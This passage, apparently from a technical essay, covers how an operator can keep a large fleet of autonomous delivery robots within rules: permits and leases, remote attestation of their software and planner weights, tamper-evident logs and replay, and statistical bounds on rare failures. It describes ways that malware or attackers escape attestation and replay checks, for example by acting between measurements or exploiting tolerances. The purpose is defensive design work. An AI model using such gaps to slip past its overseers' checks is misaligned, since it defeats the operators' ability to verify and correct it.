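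Gallay and Falcone (2021), in *Decentralized LTL Enforcement*, replace monitors with enforcers, which can change what their own device does. The rules are in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". At each step, the enforcers work as follows:

1. They separate what the rule requires now from what it requires later. For example, "always a" becomes "a now, and always a from the next step on".
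2. One enforcer lists the possible values of the facts it controls, notes how many changes each would need, and deletes those that would break the rule.
3. It sends the list to the next enforcer, which adds its own facts in the same way.
4. When the list covers every fact in the rule, the enforcers choose the version with the fewest changes.

The first algorithm always finds the smallest correction, but its list can double with every fact, which would make it impractical for 2,000 robots. In a second algorithm, each enforcer picks the best option based on the information it has and passes on only that one. This keeps the messages small, but the final correction may be larger than necessary.

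Gallay and Falcone illustrate the second algorithm with a crossroads where exactly two opposite lights must be green, either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. If lights 1, 2 and 3 are about to turn green, enforcer 1 leaves its light alone, enforcer 2 keeps its light from turning green, and the other two need no change, which is the smallest possible correction. If lights 1, 2 and 4 are about to turn green, the best correction would change only light 1. But nothing requires a change when enforcer 1 chooses, so it leaves its light alone and the other three all have to change theirs.

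Both algorithms need more reliable communication than a scattered fleet can guarantee. Every message must arrive unaltered and in order, and the system may not take its next step until the enforcers have finished with the current one. If the enforcers take 0.05 seconds each and a rule involves all 2,000 robots, one round takes 100 seconds. A single robot that lost its connection in an underpass would hold up all the others.

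Gallay and Falcone prove worst-case limits on the number of messages, their size and the delay, but leave implementation and measurement to future work.

Enforcers can keep a light from turning green, but once a robot is in the square, they can't undo that. To enforce Rule 4, they would have to act on requests to enter. They would then work much like a server that grants entries one at a time, and would depend on the connection in the same way.

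### Entry permits issued in advance

The operator can avoid this dependence by dividing up the limit before the robots need it. The server issues 20 entry permits, and no robot may enter the square without one. If robot i holds kᵢ permits, the server ensures that

k₁ + k₂ + … + k₂₀₀₀ ≤ 20

Each robot in the square uses one permit, so there can never be more than 20 robots there. An on-device check only has to confirm that the robot holds a valid permit, so the robot doesn't need to count the others or have a connection when it enters.

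Database designers call this method escrow, and it dates from the 1980s. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) uses it in a "Bounded Counter", which several computers can reduce independently without taking it below a minimum. Each computer keeps a record of its rights:

rights held = rights created + rights received − rights given away − rights used

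In one example, a computer has created 30 rights, given 10 to each of two others and used 5, so it can still use 5 without contacting any other computer. When its rights run out, any further reduction fails until it gets more.

Only changes that could break the limit need a right. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) gives the example of a health system's budget that must never become negative. Purchases need a right, but anyone may record incoming payments at any time. Likewise, a robot needs a permit to enter the station square but not to leave it.

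Robots can also pass permits to each other without the server. A robot that has left the square can send its permit over a short-range radio link to one waiting outside. It must delete its own copy before sending the permit. If the message is lost, no robot can use that place for a while, but two robots never hold the same permit.

Suppose five permit holders go offline. The server can't determine whether they are in the square, on their way or parked with a flat battery. It must count all five places as taken, which leaves only 15 for the rest of the fleet. Without an expiry time, those five places could stay unavailable for days.

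### Reclaiming a permit safely

An expiry time makes the permit a kind of lease. The server may reissue it only if the previous holder is certain to have left the square, but the server and the holder may measure time slightly differently. *Bodega* (2025), a paper on replicated data stores, gives the standard rule. If a lease lasts t and the clock error over that time is at most Δ, the holder stops relying on the lease after t − Δ, and the issuer waits until t + Δ before treating it as expired.

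Suppose a permit lasts ten minutes and each timer may be off by up to one second over that period. The robot starts its timer when it requests the permit, and the server starts its own when it issues the permit. The robot must be out of the square when its timer shows 9:59, which is at most ten minutes after the request. The server reissues the permit when its timer shows 10:01, which is at least ten minutes after it first issued the permit. The robot made its request before the server issued the permit, so it has always left by the time the server reissues it.

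If the robot started its timer only when the permit arrived, and the message took 30 seconds, the robot could still be in the square almost half a minute after the server had given its place away.

This rule needs timers that run at nearly the same rate, but the clocks do not have to show the same time of day. Programmers often use the wrong kind of clock for these timers. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) examined two implementations of a lease protocol and found that every lease timer read the ordinary wall clock, which can jump when someone corrects it. If a correction sets a robot's clock back five minutes while the robot is in the square, it will stay five minutes too long. Operating systems offer a monotonic clock, which never runs backwards, but neither implementation used it. The paper also found a sequence in which a request from an abandoned attempt overwrote a competitor's valid lease,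 so two computers owned the lease at once without any clock error.

A backup that replaces the server without a complete list of permits has to wait a full permit period before issuing new ones. *LeaseGuard* (2025), which deals with groups of database servers, describes a case in which timers are not enough and the servers need clocks with a known maximum error. Two successive replacements can calculate different end times for an earlier server's lease, because each measures from the moment it last copied a record.

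A computer can stop using an expired lease at once, but a robot needs time to drive out of the square. If that can take 90 seconds, the robot must start leaving when its timer shows 8:29. It may still break down or be blocked by a crowd, which Rule 1 forbids it to push through. In either case, its permit expires while it is still in the square, and the server may admit a twenty-first robot without detecting that the square is full.

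The operator can guard against this by issuing only 18 permits. The limit then holds as long as no more than two robots are stuck in the square with expired permits. That assumption depends on breakdowns and crowds, and only experience in the square can support it. Stopping on the spot is also a poor fallback here, because a stopped robot still takes up a place in the square.

As with street closures, a lower limit takes full effect only once the permits of unreachable robots have expired.

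### What permits cost in efficiency

Permits reserve places for robots that are not yet using them. Suppose each robot spends two minutes driving to the square and four minutes in it. With perfect, instant information, 20 places could serve 300 visits an hour, because each place would be free again after four minutes. If each robot obtains its permit before setting off and returns it on leaving the square, it holds the permit for six minutes, and the maximum falls to 200 visits an hour. If robots never return permits early, each permit runs for its full ten minutes, and the maximum is 120.

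Lost connections tie up places for longer when permits last longer. If five holders lose connection just after receiving ten-minute permits, they tie up about 50 place-minutes in total, compared with 300 for one-hour permits. But a permit has to last long enough for a robot to reach the square, do its work and leave. Clock error matters much less, since a one-second margin at each end takes up only 0.3% of a ten-minute permit.

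Permits can also be in the wrong place. If the operator gives ten permits each to depots north and south of the station, robots may queue in the north while permits lie unused in the south. The depots can exchange permits while they are connected, but if the connection fails, each can use only the permits it already holds.

An operator with a reliable network might reasonably prefer to have the server approve every entry and accept that disconnected robots stay out. Permits are worth the trouble if robots often lose contact near the square and still need to enter.

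### Which joint rules can be split

A joint rule J can be split if there are local rules L₁, …, Lₙ, one for each device, such that

L₁ and L₂ and … and Lₙ together imply J

Each device then enforces its own rule, and nobody has to observe the whole fleet. The local rules are usually stricter than J, so they also forbid some harmless behaviour.

| Joint rule | Local rule | What the fleet gives up |
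|---|---|---|
| At most 20 robots in the square | Enter only with a permit | Places reserved for robots that are elsewhere or out of contact |
| 50 chargers together draw at most 500 kW | Each charger draws at most 10 kW | Power that idle chargers leave unused |
| Drones stay at least 50 m apart | Each drone stays at least 25 m inside its own zone | Airspace along the borders between zones |

Limits on things that devices use up need extra care. Suppose a city allows 500 robot trips a night through a residential street, and a robot that has been allotted five of them goes offline. It can't make any more trips after its permission expires, but it may already have made all five, so the server has to count them as used until the robot reports. This differs from a permit for the square, which can go to another robot once it expires because its holder has left.

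*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) deals with the same problem for software agents that share a budget. When the agents lose contact, anything one group spends is no longer available to the other. The paper also allocates exclusive shares of the budget in advance, and adds records of who delegated which share and what the agents still have to settle.

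The server can partly enforce a minimum number of robots in a district. If a district must always have at least five robots and eight are there, the server can issue three exit permits. This limits how many robots leave on their own, but the number can still fall below five if robots break down.

Fair service is harder to enforce. Suppose the city requires average waiting times in any two districts to differ by no more than 20%. A permit can keep a robot out of a district, but it can't make customers order at convenient times or make a delivery succeed. The operator could assign a fixed number of robots to each district, but the right number changes with demand, and a robot that is out of contact has no current data on demand elsewhere.

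Rules that compare several runs are also difficult to enforce in theory. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) presents an enforcement method for a known number of runs processed in parallel. It also shows that when runs come one after another and their number isn't fixed in advance, enforcement is undecidable in general, although it is possible for simpler cases or with partial guarantees. Deliveries over a year are closer to this second case, so a city can more realistically check fairness from delivery records and order a correction for the following month.

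A fleet-wide limit on traffic jams is hard to divide into limits for each device, because no single device causes a definite share of a jam. If four cars reach a crossroads together and each must give way to the car on its right, all four wait, even though each is obeying the rule. In longer queues, a car that brakes correctly for a pedestrian makes the car behind it brake too, and the delay can spread backwards without any vehicle being faulty.

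The operator can limit the number of its own robots in each street, which reduces part of the problem to counting them. But the number a street can take without jamming changes with the weather, roadworks, and other vehicles and pedestrians, which can enter without a permit. A low limit would prevent more jams but leave the street underused on most days. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), another overview of the field, treats it as an open question which shared rules in general can be enforced without constant coordination.

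## Proving remotely what a device is running

Monitors and permits protect people only if the robots run the software that enforces them. A robot may have had a failed update, or it may contain a technician's old test version or malware. Remote attestation lets the operator check the robot's software from a distance. Protected hardware on the robot signs a report on the software the robot holds, and a server compares the report with a list of approved versions.

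### Attesting one device

Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), in *Remote Attestation*, a literature review, describe the usual exchange between the two sides. For a delivery robot, it would work like this:

1. The server generates a random number n, called a nonce, and sends it to the robot.
2. Protected code on the robot calculates a hash h of the software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the software changes.
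3. The hardware signs h and n together with a secret key that the robot's ordinary software cannot read.
4. The server checks the signature, checks that n is the number it has just sent, and looks for h on its list of approved values.

Without the nonce, malware could save a good report from before the infection and send it again whenever the server asked.

Many devices use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) for this, a small security chip with registers that hold hashes of code or data. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. As Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESAU*, explain, it can only extend the existing value:

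new value = H(old value ‖ digest)

H is the hash function, the digest is the hash of the next piece of software, and ‖ means concatenation. During start-up, each program hashes the next one before running it and extends the register. The final value therefore depends on every program and on the order in which they started. The operator has to include the planner's weights in this chain. Otherwise, someone could replace the weights file and the robot would still pass the check.

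In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation* (2026), Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues fitted a TPM to a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. The robot had to pass an attestation check before it could join the fleet's network. The check added 314 milliseconds to start-up. The live test used one robot and ran the check only at start-up. Hsu and colleagues measured 529 milliseconds per attestation on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, and put the bulk price of a TPM at $0.20 to $0.80. Neither the delay nor the price should deter a delivery fleet operator.

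The server's share of the work is also small. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, a laptop verified a signature of an older type in 0.07 milliseconds, so it could verify 2,000 in about 0.14 seconds. If the fleet contains 24 combinations of hardware, software and compression, the server needs 24 sets of approved values. It can then renew a robot's lease only if the robot's report is valid, so a robot with unapproved software soon loses permission to enter new streets. This works only if the software that checks the lease is intact.

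### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a device with a particular key held particular code and weights, in the parts of memory the hardware measured, at the time of the measurement. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) likewise limits the claim to the time of the attestation request.

An attestation report shows that a robot runs the version that engineers tested. Evidence that this version behaves well has to come from the tests. If the approved planner mistakes a roadworks barrier for a parked bicycle and the tests missed the error, all 2,000 robots can send valid reports and then drive into the closed street.

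A matching hash also does not prove that the code runs in the intended order. According to *C-FLAT*, a paper on attesting how a program runs, most existing methods check only whether harmless software was loaded at the start. An attacker who exploits a programming error can make the program run its own instructions in an unintended order without changing the stored code or its hash.

The sensors may also supply false data. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) notes that the security features of ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, protect messages from tampering once they enter the communication system but cannot establish that the messages match the robot's physical surroundings. Attestation has the same limit, so a robot whose lidar beams pass through a glass door can send a valid report while driving towards the door.

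Physical access is a particular problem for delivery robots because they stand unattended on public pavements. Banks and colleagues report that most attestation protocols assume nobody tampers with the hardware. A thief who extracts a robot's signing key can sign false reports on another computer. Tamper-resistant coatings make this harder, but the server can't detect who has opened the robot's case.

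### Changes between measurements

Malware can escape detection in the gap between two measurements of a robot by infecting it just after the first and erasing itself before the second. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) identifies another gap, between measurements of different devices. If a server attests robot A at 12:00 and robot B at 12:05, and an attacker alters A at 12:02, the server has two good reports at 12:05 and may wrongly treat both robots as sound. The paper's method, TRAIN, narrows this gap by starting the measurements at almost the same time on every device.

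TRAIN can use either of two hardware designs to deal with the first gap. One records when program memory last changed and keeps that record where no software can alter it. If the last change came before the last good report, the program has stayed the same since that report, so the device doesn't need to hash all of it again. The other blocks every change except an authenticated update and resets the device if software tries to make any other change. Both designs suit a small monitor that rarely changes. They target simple processors with at most about 64 kilobytes of memory, so they would protect a robot's braking controller more easily than its planner.

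A TPM can also prevent a violation instead of only reporting it, even without the server. In the scheme by Hsu and colleagues, the chip stores a secret that it releases only while its registers hold the approved values. The operator of the invented fleet could use such a secret to unlock the motor controller, so that a robot that started with altered software would stay parked even with no connection.

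Hsu and colleagues recommend a full attestation every 30 to 60 minutes, with the device checking its own registers every 2 to 5 seconds in between. They acknowledge that earlier research offers no practical standard for choosing the interval. The local check catches a change only if some component measures the altered code and extends the register.

### Attesting a fleet through its neighbours

The server can check each delivery robot directly over the mobile network, but sensors in a factory or robots in a mine may be able to communicate only with their neighbours. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) presented the first attestation scheme for groups of devices connected in this way.

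When a device joins the group, it exchanges certificates with its neighbours and agrees on a shared key with each of them. The operator signs each certificate, which contains the approved hash of the device's software. To start an attestation, the verifier sends a random number to any one device. That device sends a request to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. Each device treats the first neighbour that contacts it as its parent, so the requests form a tree.

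The answers travel back up the tree. Each parent compares its children's measurements with the approved hashes and adds up how many devices below it passed and how many took part. Suppose robot A is at the top, B and C are its children, and B and C each have two children. If all the software is intact, B reports that 2 out of 2 passed. A checks B and raises the count to 3 out of 3, adds the same result for C's branch, and sends the verifier a signed total of 6 out of 6 with a measurement of its own software. If one of B's children has altered software, the total is 5 out of 6.

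Only A has to produce a public-key signature, which is slow on a simple processor. The others use faster codes based on their shared keys. Devices at the same level can also work at the same time, so the running time depends on the number of levels. A tree in which each device has two children needs only 20 levels for a million devices.

In simulations of tree-shaped networks with up to a million devices, Asokan and colleagues report times of at most about 1.6 seconds on 24 MHz processors. On 8 MHz processors, the plotted times are below 25 seconds. The 8 MHz times apparently leave out A's signature, because they separately estimate that it takes about 57 seconds on that hardware.

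The scheme by Hsu and colleagues also uses a tree. It is meant for owners who do not fully trust the cloud service that manages their devices. In a simulation, it attested 100,000 devices in 3.2 seconds when each device had two children in the tree, and in 1.7 seconds when each had eight. But the paper also reports 5.3 seconds for a single path of five levels, which is hard to reconcile with 3.2 seconds for a tree of about 17 levels, so the simulated times may be too low.

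Asokan and colleagues suggest attesting a random sample to save time in very large groups. For more than 100,000 devices, they calculate that a sample of about 9% gives 95% confidence with a margin of 1 percentage point. Such a sample can estimate what share of the devices is sound, but it has a 91% chance of missing a single altered robot.

### Devices that move or lose contact

SEDA needs every device to stay reachable and the tree to keep its shape until all the results are in. If C drives out of range in the seven-robot example, A loses the results for C and both robots below it. The verifier then receives 3 instead of 6 and cannot tell whether C has been altered or is only out of range. SEDA counts devices that don't respond as compromised, which makes sense for machines bolted to a factory floor but would cause frequent false alarms in a delivery fleet.

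Large AI models make this worse because they take longer to measure. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, found that a 1 GHz test board needed 0.29 seconds to measure 10 megabytes, and that the time grew in proportion to memory size. At that rate, a planner with 1 gigabyte of weights would take 29 seconds. Two robots driving directly away from each other at 1.78 m/s each would be more than 100 m apart by then. A newer processor would be faster, but the robots might still lose their radio link before the measurement finishes. Asokan and colleagues describe a variant that forwards messages to a device's original parent after the devices have moved, but this adds traffic and still needs a route between the two.

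*PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) does not use the tree. At an agreed time, each device measures its own software and compares the result with a stored list of approved hashes. It then broadcasts a table with two bits for every device in the group: 10 for healthy, 00 for compromised and 11 for unknown. A device that receives a table combines it with its own, keeping a 1 only where both tables have one. "Unknown" and "healthy" therefore combine to "healthy", while "compromised" overrides both. The tables spread whenever two devices meet, and the verifier can collect the results from any healthy device.

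In simulations of about 8,200 randomly moving devices, at least 95% had results for at least 95% of the group in under 70 seconds. A table for 2,000 robots takes up 500 bytes. Because the table has a separate value for "unknown", a robot that is merely out of range isn't marked as compromised. However, the version that Ambrosin and colleagues tested gives every device the same secret key, so an attacker who extracts it from one stolen robot can forge results for all of them. *PADS* also assumes that the list of approved hashes rarely or never changes, so it is poorly suited to a fleet that gets a new planner every two weeks.

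Drone researchers face similar difficulties. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) suggests PADS for drone swarms whose connections change often and lists another protocol designed to check that every drone in a moving swarm has an up-to-date configuration.

A robot that is alone for hours can't pass messages to anyone. ERASMUS handles this by having the device measure itself on a schedule and hand over the history later. Each record contains three items:

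Mₜ = (t, H(memₜ), MAC(t, H(memₜ)))

Here t is the time, memₜ is the content of the memory at that time, and the MAC is a code that only someone with the secret key can calculate. The device can keep these records in ordinary, unprotected storage. Malware can delete or alter them, but it can't forge a replacement without the key, and a missing or damaged record counts as a sign of tampering. The collection step, in which the device hands over its records, took only 0.015 milliseconds on the 1 GHz board.

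The device overwrites its oldest records when its storage is full. If a robot measures itself every ten minutes and has room for 144 records, it can be out of contact for 24 hours without losing any. After 30 hours, it has overwritten the records from the first six.

Malware that arrives and leaves between two measurements still escapes detection. If an infection lasts two minutes and comes at a random moment, measuring every ten minutes has a 20% chance of catching it. An attacker who knows the schedule can avoid every measurement, so Carpent and colleagues suggest irregular intervals that the device derives from its secret key.

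Measuring also keeps a simple processor busy, for 7 seconds on an 8 MHz device with 10 kilobytes of memory. A robot can't stop checking for pedestrians for that long. It could postpone a measurement until it is parked, but malware could then avoid being measured by always reporting that the robot is busy. The operator therefore has to decide which postponements to accept, for example by comparing them with the robot's delivery times.

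### Devices that learn locally

All these schemes depend on a list of approved hashes. Banks and colleagues note that the verifier must know which memory states the device can be in. That is manageable for a fleet with 24 known combinations, but a robot that trains on its own streets ends up with weights that exist nowhere else. The hash of those weights won't be on the list, whether the training made the robot better or worse.

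The server can't accept hashes that are "close enough" either, because changing one weight slightly produces a completely different hash. Comparing two hashes shows only whether the weights are identical. To attest such a robot, an operator has to attest something other than a known set of weights.

The simplest choice is to attest only the parts that stay fixed. The hardware measures the monitor, the fallback and their settings separately from the planner, and the server ignores the planner's hash. This is enough for Rule 1 or Rule 2 of the invented fleet, because the proof that the monitor keeps a robot within these rules doesn't depend on the planner's weights. The measurement must include the settings, since a genuine monitor configured for braking of 3 m/s² would intervene too late on a robot that can manage only 1.5 m/s². The report also can't show that the planner has no other path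 to the motors, so engineers have to establish that from the hardware design.

This answer fails if the monitor's perception software also learns. The operator can freeze that software, or base the monitor on a simple distance measurement.

A second option is to attest how the weights were produced. An approved training program runs in a protected part of the processor. After each session, the hardware signs the hashes of the old weights, the training program, the data and the new weights. The server can then follow the signed records from the approved starting weights to the current ones. The program can also enforce limits, such as a maximum distance from the starting weights, by not saving new weights that exceed them.

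These records prove where the weights came from, but not that the device will behave well. The robot described earlier followed its learning rule exactly and still learned to brake less readily because of windblown leaves.

The third answer is to accept new weights only after the robot has tested them on its stored scenes. A protected program has to run the test. If the planner passes, the hardware signs a certificate containing the hash of the weights, the version of the test and the score. The robot loads only weights that have a certificate. SEDA uses certificates similarly for ordinary updates, where neighbours replace the old approved hash once they receive the operator's certificate for the new one. Here the robot's own test program would have to issue the certificate.

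The training program must not be able to read the test scenes, or the planner could learn the answers. The hardware should also sign a record of each failed attempt, so that the operator is warned when a robot might get an unsafe update past the test by trying repeatedly.

| What the hardware attests | What the server can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed monitor and fallback | The approved check was on the robot | How well the planner drives |
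| Training program and its limits | The weights came from an approved procedure | Whether the procedure produced a good planner |
| Result of a test on the device | These exact weights passed a known test | Behaviour in scenes that the test leaves out |

Attesting the monitor is the best choice for a fixed boundary, because the other two options leave the boundary dependent on the planner. Those options are still useful for anything the monitor doesn't check. If the only protection against entering a closed street is the planner's ability to recognise barriers, a test with recorded barriers is much better evidence than a correct training record.

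If a fleet reconnects regularly, a more conventional option is also available: each robot uploads its new weights and keeps using the old ones until the server has tested the new version. If each test covers 5,000 scenes at a tenth of a second per scene, testing 2,000 planners takes about 278 hours of computing, or under six hours on 50 machines. Every robot then runs weights with an approved hash, so ordinary attestation works again. The operator pays for the computing and the data traffic, and a robot that is out of contact cannot adopt what it has learned.

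### Tamper-evident logs

Attestation covers a robot's software but not its actions. To check those, the operator needs a log they can trust even if it stayed on the robot throughout an outage.

A common method links the records in a chain, using the same operation as the TPM's registers. If rᵢ is the i-th record, the robot calculates

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Altering record 500 changes c₅₀₀ and every later value. Malware could recalculate the whole chain, so the protected hardware also has to sign the latest value at regular intervals, say once a minute, along with the time and a counter that only goes up. After an outage, the server checks that the chain continues from the last value it received and that no counter value is missing. Malware can still suppress or invent records in the minute before the next signature. If it controls the program that writes the log, it can add false records from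 then on, but it can't rewrite records the hardware has already signed.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes tamper-evident records for every decision of an office software agent. It draws on the old computer security principle that a system that can't prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. A test implementation detected tampering as designed. Robots produce far more data. Ten decisions a second at 200 bytes each come to about 72 megabytes in a ten-hour day, which a robot can easily store. But if each of its twelve cameras takes ten one-megabyte images a second, they produce more than 4 terabytes in the same time. An operator would probably keep full sensor data only for the seconds around an intervention by the monitor, plus some random samples.

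The server can check some rules with little more than the log of decisions. It can compare logged positions with the service area to check Rule 2, or with the list of closed streets to check Rule 3. For Rule 4, it can combine the logs of all the robots and look for times when more than 20 were in the station square. It can't be sure there were no such times until the last missing robot reconnects.

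### Replay after reconnection

Logs also let the operator check whether the approved planner produced the recorded actions. The server feeds the logged sensor data, memory and random seed into its own copy of the planner and compares the results with the log. A large difference suggests that the robot ran other software or that someone falsified the inputs.

The comparison needs a numerical tolerance because the server's processor may round differently from the robot's. In the earlier example of a robot at a kerb, waiting scored 2.0156, while crossing scored 2 or 2.0313 depending on the order of addition. Suppose the robot calculated 2.0313 and crossed, but the server calculates 2 and selects waiting. A test that required the same action would wrongly flag a robot that ran the approved planner. If the server instead compares the scores and allows a difference of 0.05, it accepts the log as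 consistent with the approved planner, but would still reject a logged score of 2.6.

To set the tolerance, engineers can run the same recorded inputs on robots of every hardware type and measure how far their scores differ from the server's. They should replay each decision from its own logged inputs, because small differences could otherwise grow from one decision to the next.

An attacker could also exploit the tolerance by altering a planner to add 0.04 to every score for crossing, and each decision would still pass. Over thousands of decisions, the server could detect the change because the differences would all be in the same direction, while rounding errors would usually fall on both sides. Alternatively, the operator could keep one computer of each robot hardware type at the depot. If it runs exactly the same program in the same way as the robots, the operator can require identical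 results and needs no tolerance.

Replay and log review come too late to prevent a violation. Suppose a robot loses its connection at noon, and a programming error makes it ignore the expiry of its lease. It enters Mill Street at 1:30 p.m., while a crew is working there, and reconnects at 4 p.m. The operator then learns from the log what happened, and engineers can find the error and send a corrected version to every connected robot. Robots that are still offline keep the faulty version and can enter closed streets until they reconnect.

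## What operating records prove at fleet scale

Attestation and logs let an operator establish which software a robot ran and what the robot did. With enough of these records, the operator can also estimate how often robots break a boundary. The argument's fourth premise is that scale makes rare failures common. A large fleet does have more failures than a single robot, but its operator also gathers evidence about them faster.

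### Rare failures in a large fleet

Suppose each of the 2,000 delivery robots in the invented fleet makes 500 crossings a day, counting driveways and side streets, for a total of a million. If a robot breaks Rule 1 on one crossing in a million, the operator should expect one violation a day across the fleet. A single robot would go about 2,000 days, or five and a half years, between violations.

In general, if N crossings each fail with probability p, the expected number of failures is Np, and the chance of at least one is

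1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The invented fleet has a 63% chance of at least one violation on any given day and a 99.9% chance over a week. To average no more than one violation a year, its robots could fail on at most one crossing in 365 million.

A violation does not necessarily cause an injury. If a fleet has one violation a day and one violation in 1,000 ends in a collision, the fleet has a collision about every 1,000 days.

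### The rule of three

Suppose the operator has recorded n crossings without a violation. If each crossing fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three million clean crossings therefore support an upper bound of one failure in a million, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of a record this clean. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

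*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers were involved in crashes that killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

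That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. If the cars have some fatal crashes, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that they are 20% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. Less serious events require far fewer miles. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

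Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But they carry passengers during those miles, so the public bears the risk before the evidence is complete.

How quickly the invented fleet gathers three million crossings depends on whose records the operator may combine:

| Records combined | Crossings a day | Time to reach 3 million |
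|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 robots | 1,000,000 | 3 days |
| One of 24 combinations of hardware and software (83 robots on average) | About 41,700 | 72 days |
| One robot | 500 | 6,000 days, or over 16 years |

Divergence weakens the statistical bound that operating records can support. If the operator replaces the software every 14 days, an average combination makes only about 583,000 crossings before it changes, enough for a bound of one in 194,000. If a robot has learned on its own streets and nobody may treat it as a copy of the others, it will wear out long before it makes three million crossings.

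The records also have to be complete. If the logs record only half of all violations, n crossings with no recorded violations support a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. Even with complete logs, one recorded violation raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that leave out the type of failure. A monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. In the paper's hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes each error twice. An assessor who knows only the total of four cannot rule out that all four were missed hazards. The paper shows that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Classifying the failures is also difficult, because a safe outcome after the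 monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary.

### Shared faults

The rule of three treats every crossing as an independent trial. But robots with the same planner are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, and hundreds of them may meet that situation on the same day.

Two hypothetical planners each cause an average of one violation a day. With the first, each crossing has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure. The second fails only in one rare condition, such as the first snow on newly painted road markings, which occurs on one day in 1,000 and causes 1,000 robots to break Rule 1.

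| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average violations a day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of three clean days | 5% | 99.7% |
| Clean days needed for 95% confidence that the average is no higher | 3 | About 3,000 |
| Effect of doubling the fleet on that time | Halves it | None |

Three days without a violation are good evidence that a fleet does not have the first planner's failure rate, but almost no evidence that it lacks the second planner's fault. Adding robots does not help, because that fault appears only when it snows, and the same snowfall affects them all. Staff can deal with the first planner's one violation a day, but the second planner's thousand violations in one morning could overwhelm them, much as the San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants.

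Most real fleets fall somewhere between these two cases. A rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of similar crossings in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. If three million crossings come in groups of 1,000, with each group recorded at one junction in the same weather, a correlation of 0.01 makes them equivalent to about 273,000 independent trials. The bound weakens from one in a million to about one in 91,000.

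Keeping all the robots in a fleet identical makes it easier to justify combining their records, but it also exposes the whole fleet to any shared fault. An operator who runs two different planners limits the damage from a fault in either, but gets half as much evidence about each.

### Updates and new conditions

Strictly speaking, evidence about one version of a planner doesn't apply to the next, so a company has to collect it again after each update. A large fleet can do this quickly for frequent events. If all 2,000 robots install an update at once, they can make three million crossings with it in three days. But to collect enough evidence about deaths, a company would need well over a year of driving on unchanged software, and few developers would wait that long.

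Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest one reason to keep using evidence gathered before a planner changed. If a simple safety system catches most of the planner's mistakes, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant when the planner changes. They call this a first approximation, because a new planner also makes new kinds of mistakes, which the safety system may catch less reliably.

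Operating conditions can change while the software stays the same. For example, a record of three million summer crossings includes none on ice. The operator can limit the bound to dry weather, but then has no bound for icy conditions.

### Partial pooling

An operator need not choose between treating all robots as identical and judging each one alone. Partial pooling combines a robot's own record with the fleet's. Insurers use a version of it called credibility weighting:

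estimate = Z × (robot's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (fleet average), where Z = n/(n + K)

Here n is the number of crossings the robot has made. K is larger when the robots are more alike, and a larger K gives the fleet average more weight.

Suppose a robot has made 8 emergency stops in 2,000 crossings, or 4 per 1,000, while the fleet averages 1 per 1,000. With K at 6,000, Z is 0.25 and the robot's estimated rate is 1.75 per 1,000. If the robot keeps stopping at the same rate, Z is 0.75 after 18,000 crossings in total, and the estimate is 3.25 per 1,000. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies credibility weighting to Waymo's record in different operating areas.

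The method assumes that the robots differ in a pattern the operator can estimate from the fleet. A robot with a badly mounted camera may not fit that pattern, and the fleet average will make it look safer than it is until its own record grows. K is also hard to estimate for events that have never happened. The operator can use common events such as emergency stops instead, but must assume that robots with similar numbers of emergency stops also have a similar risk of breaking Rule 1.

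### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three does not use anything the operator knew before the robots went into service, such as the proof behind an on-device check. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution that describes what an assessor believes before seeing the data. For very rare failures, the result depends heavily on the exact prior, which an assessor can seldom justify in detail.

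Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate meets an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest confidence in the final claim. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

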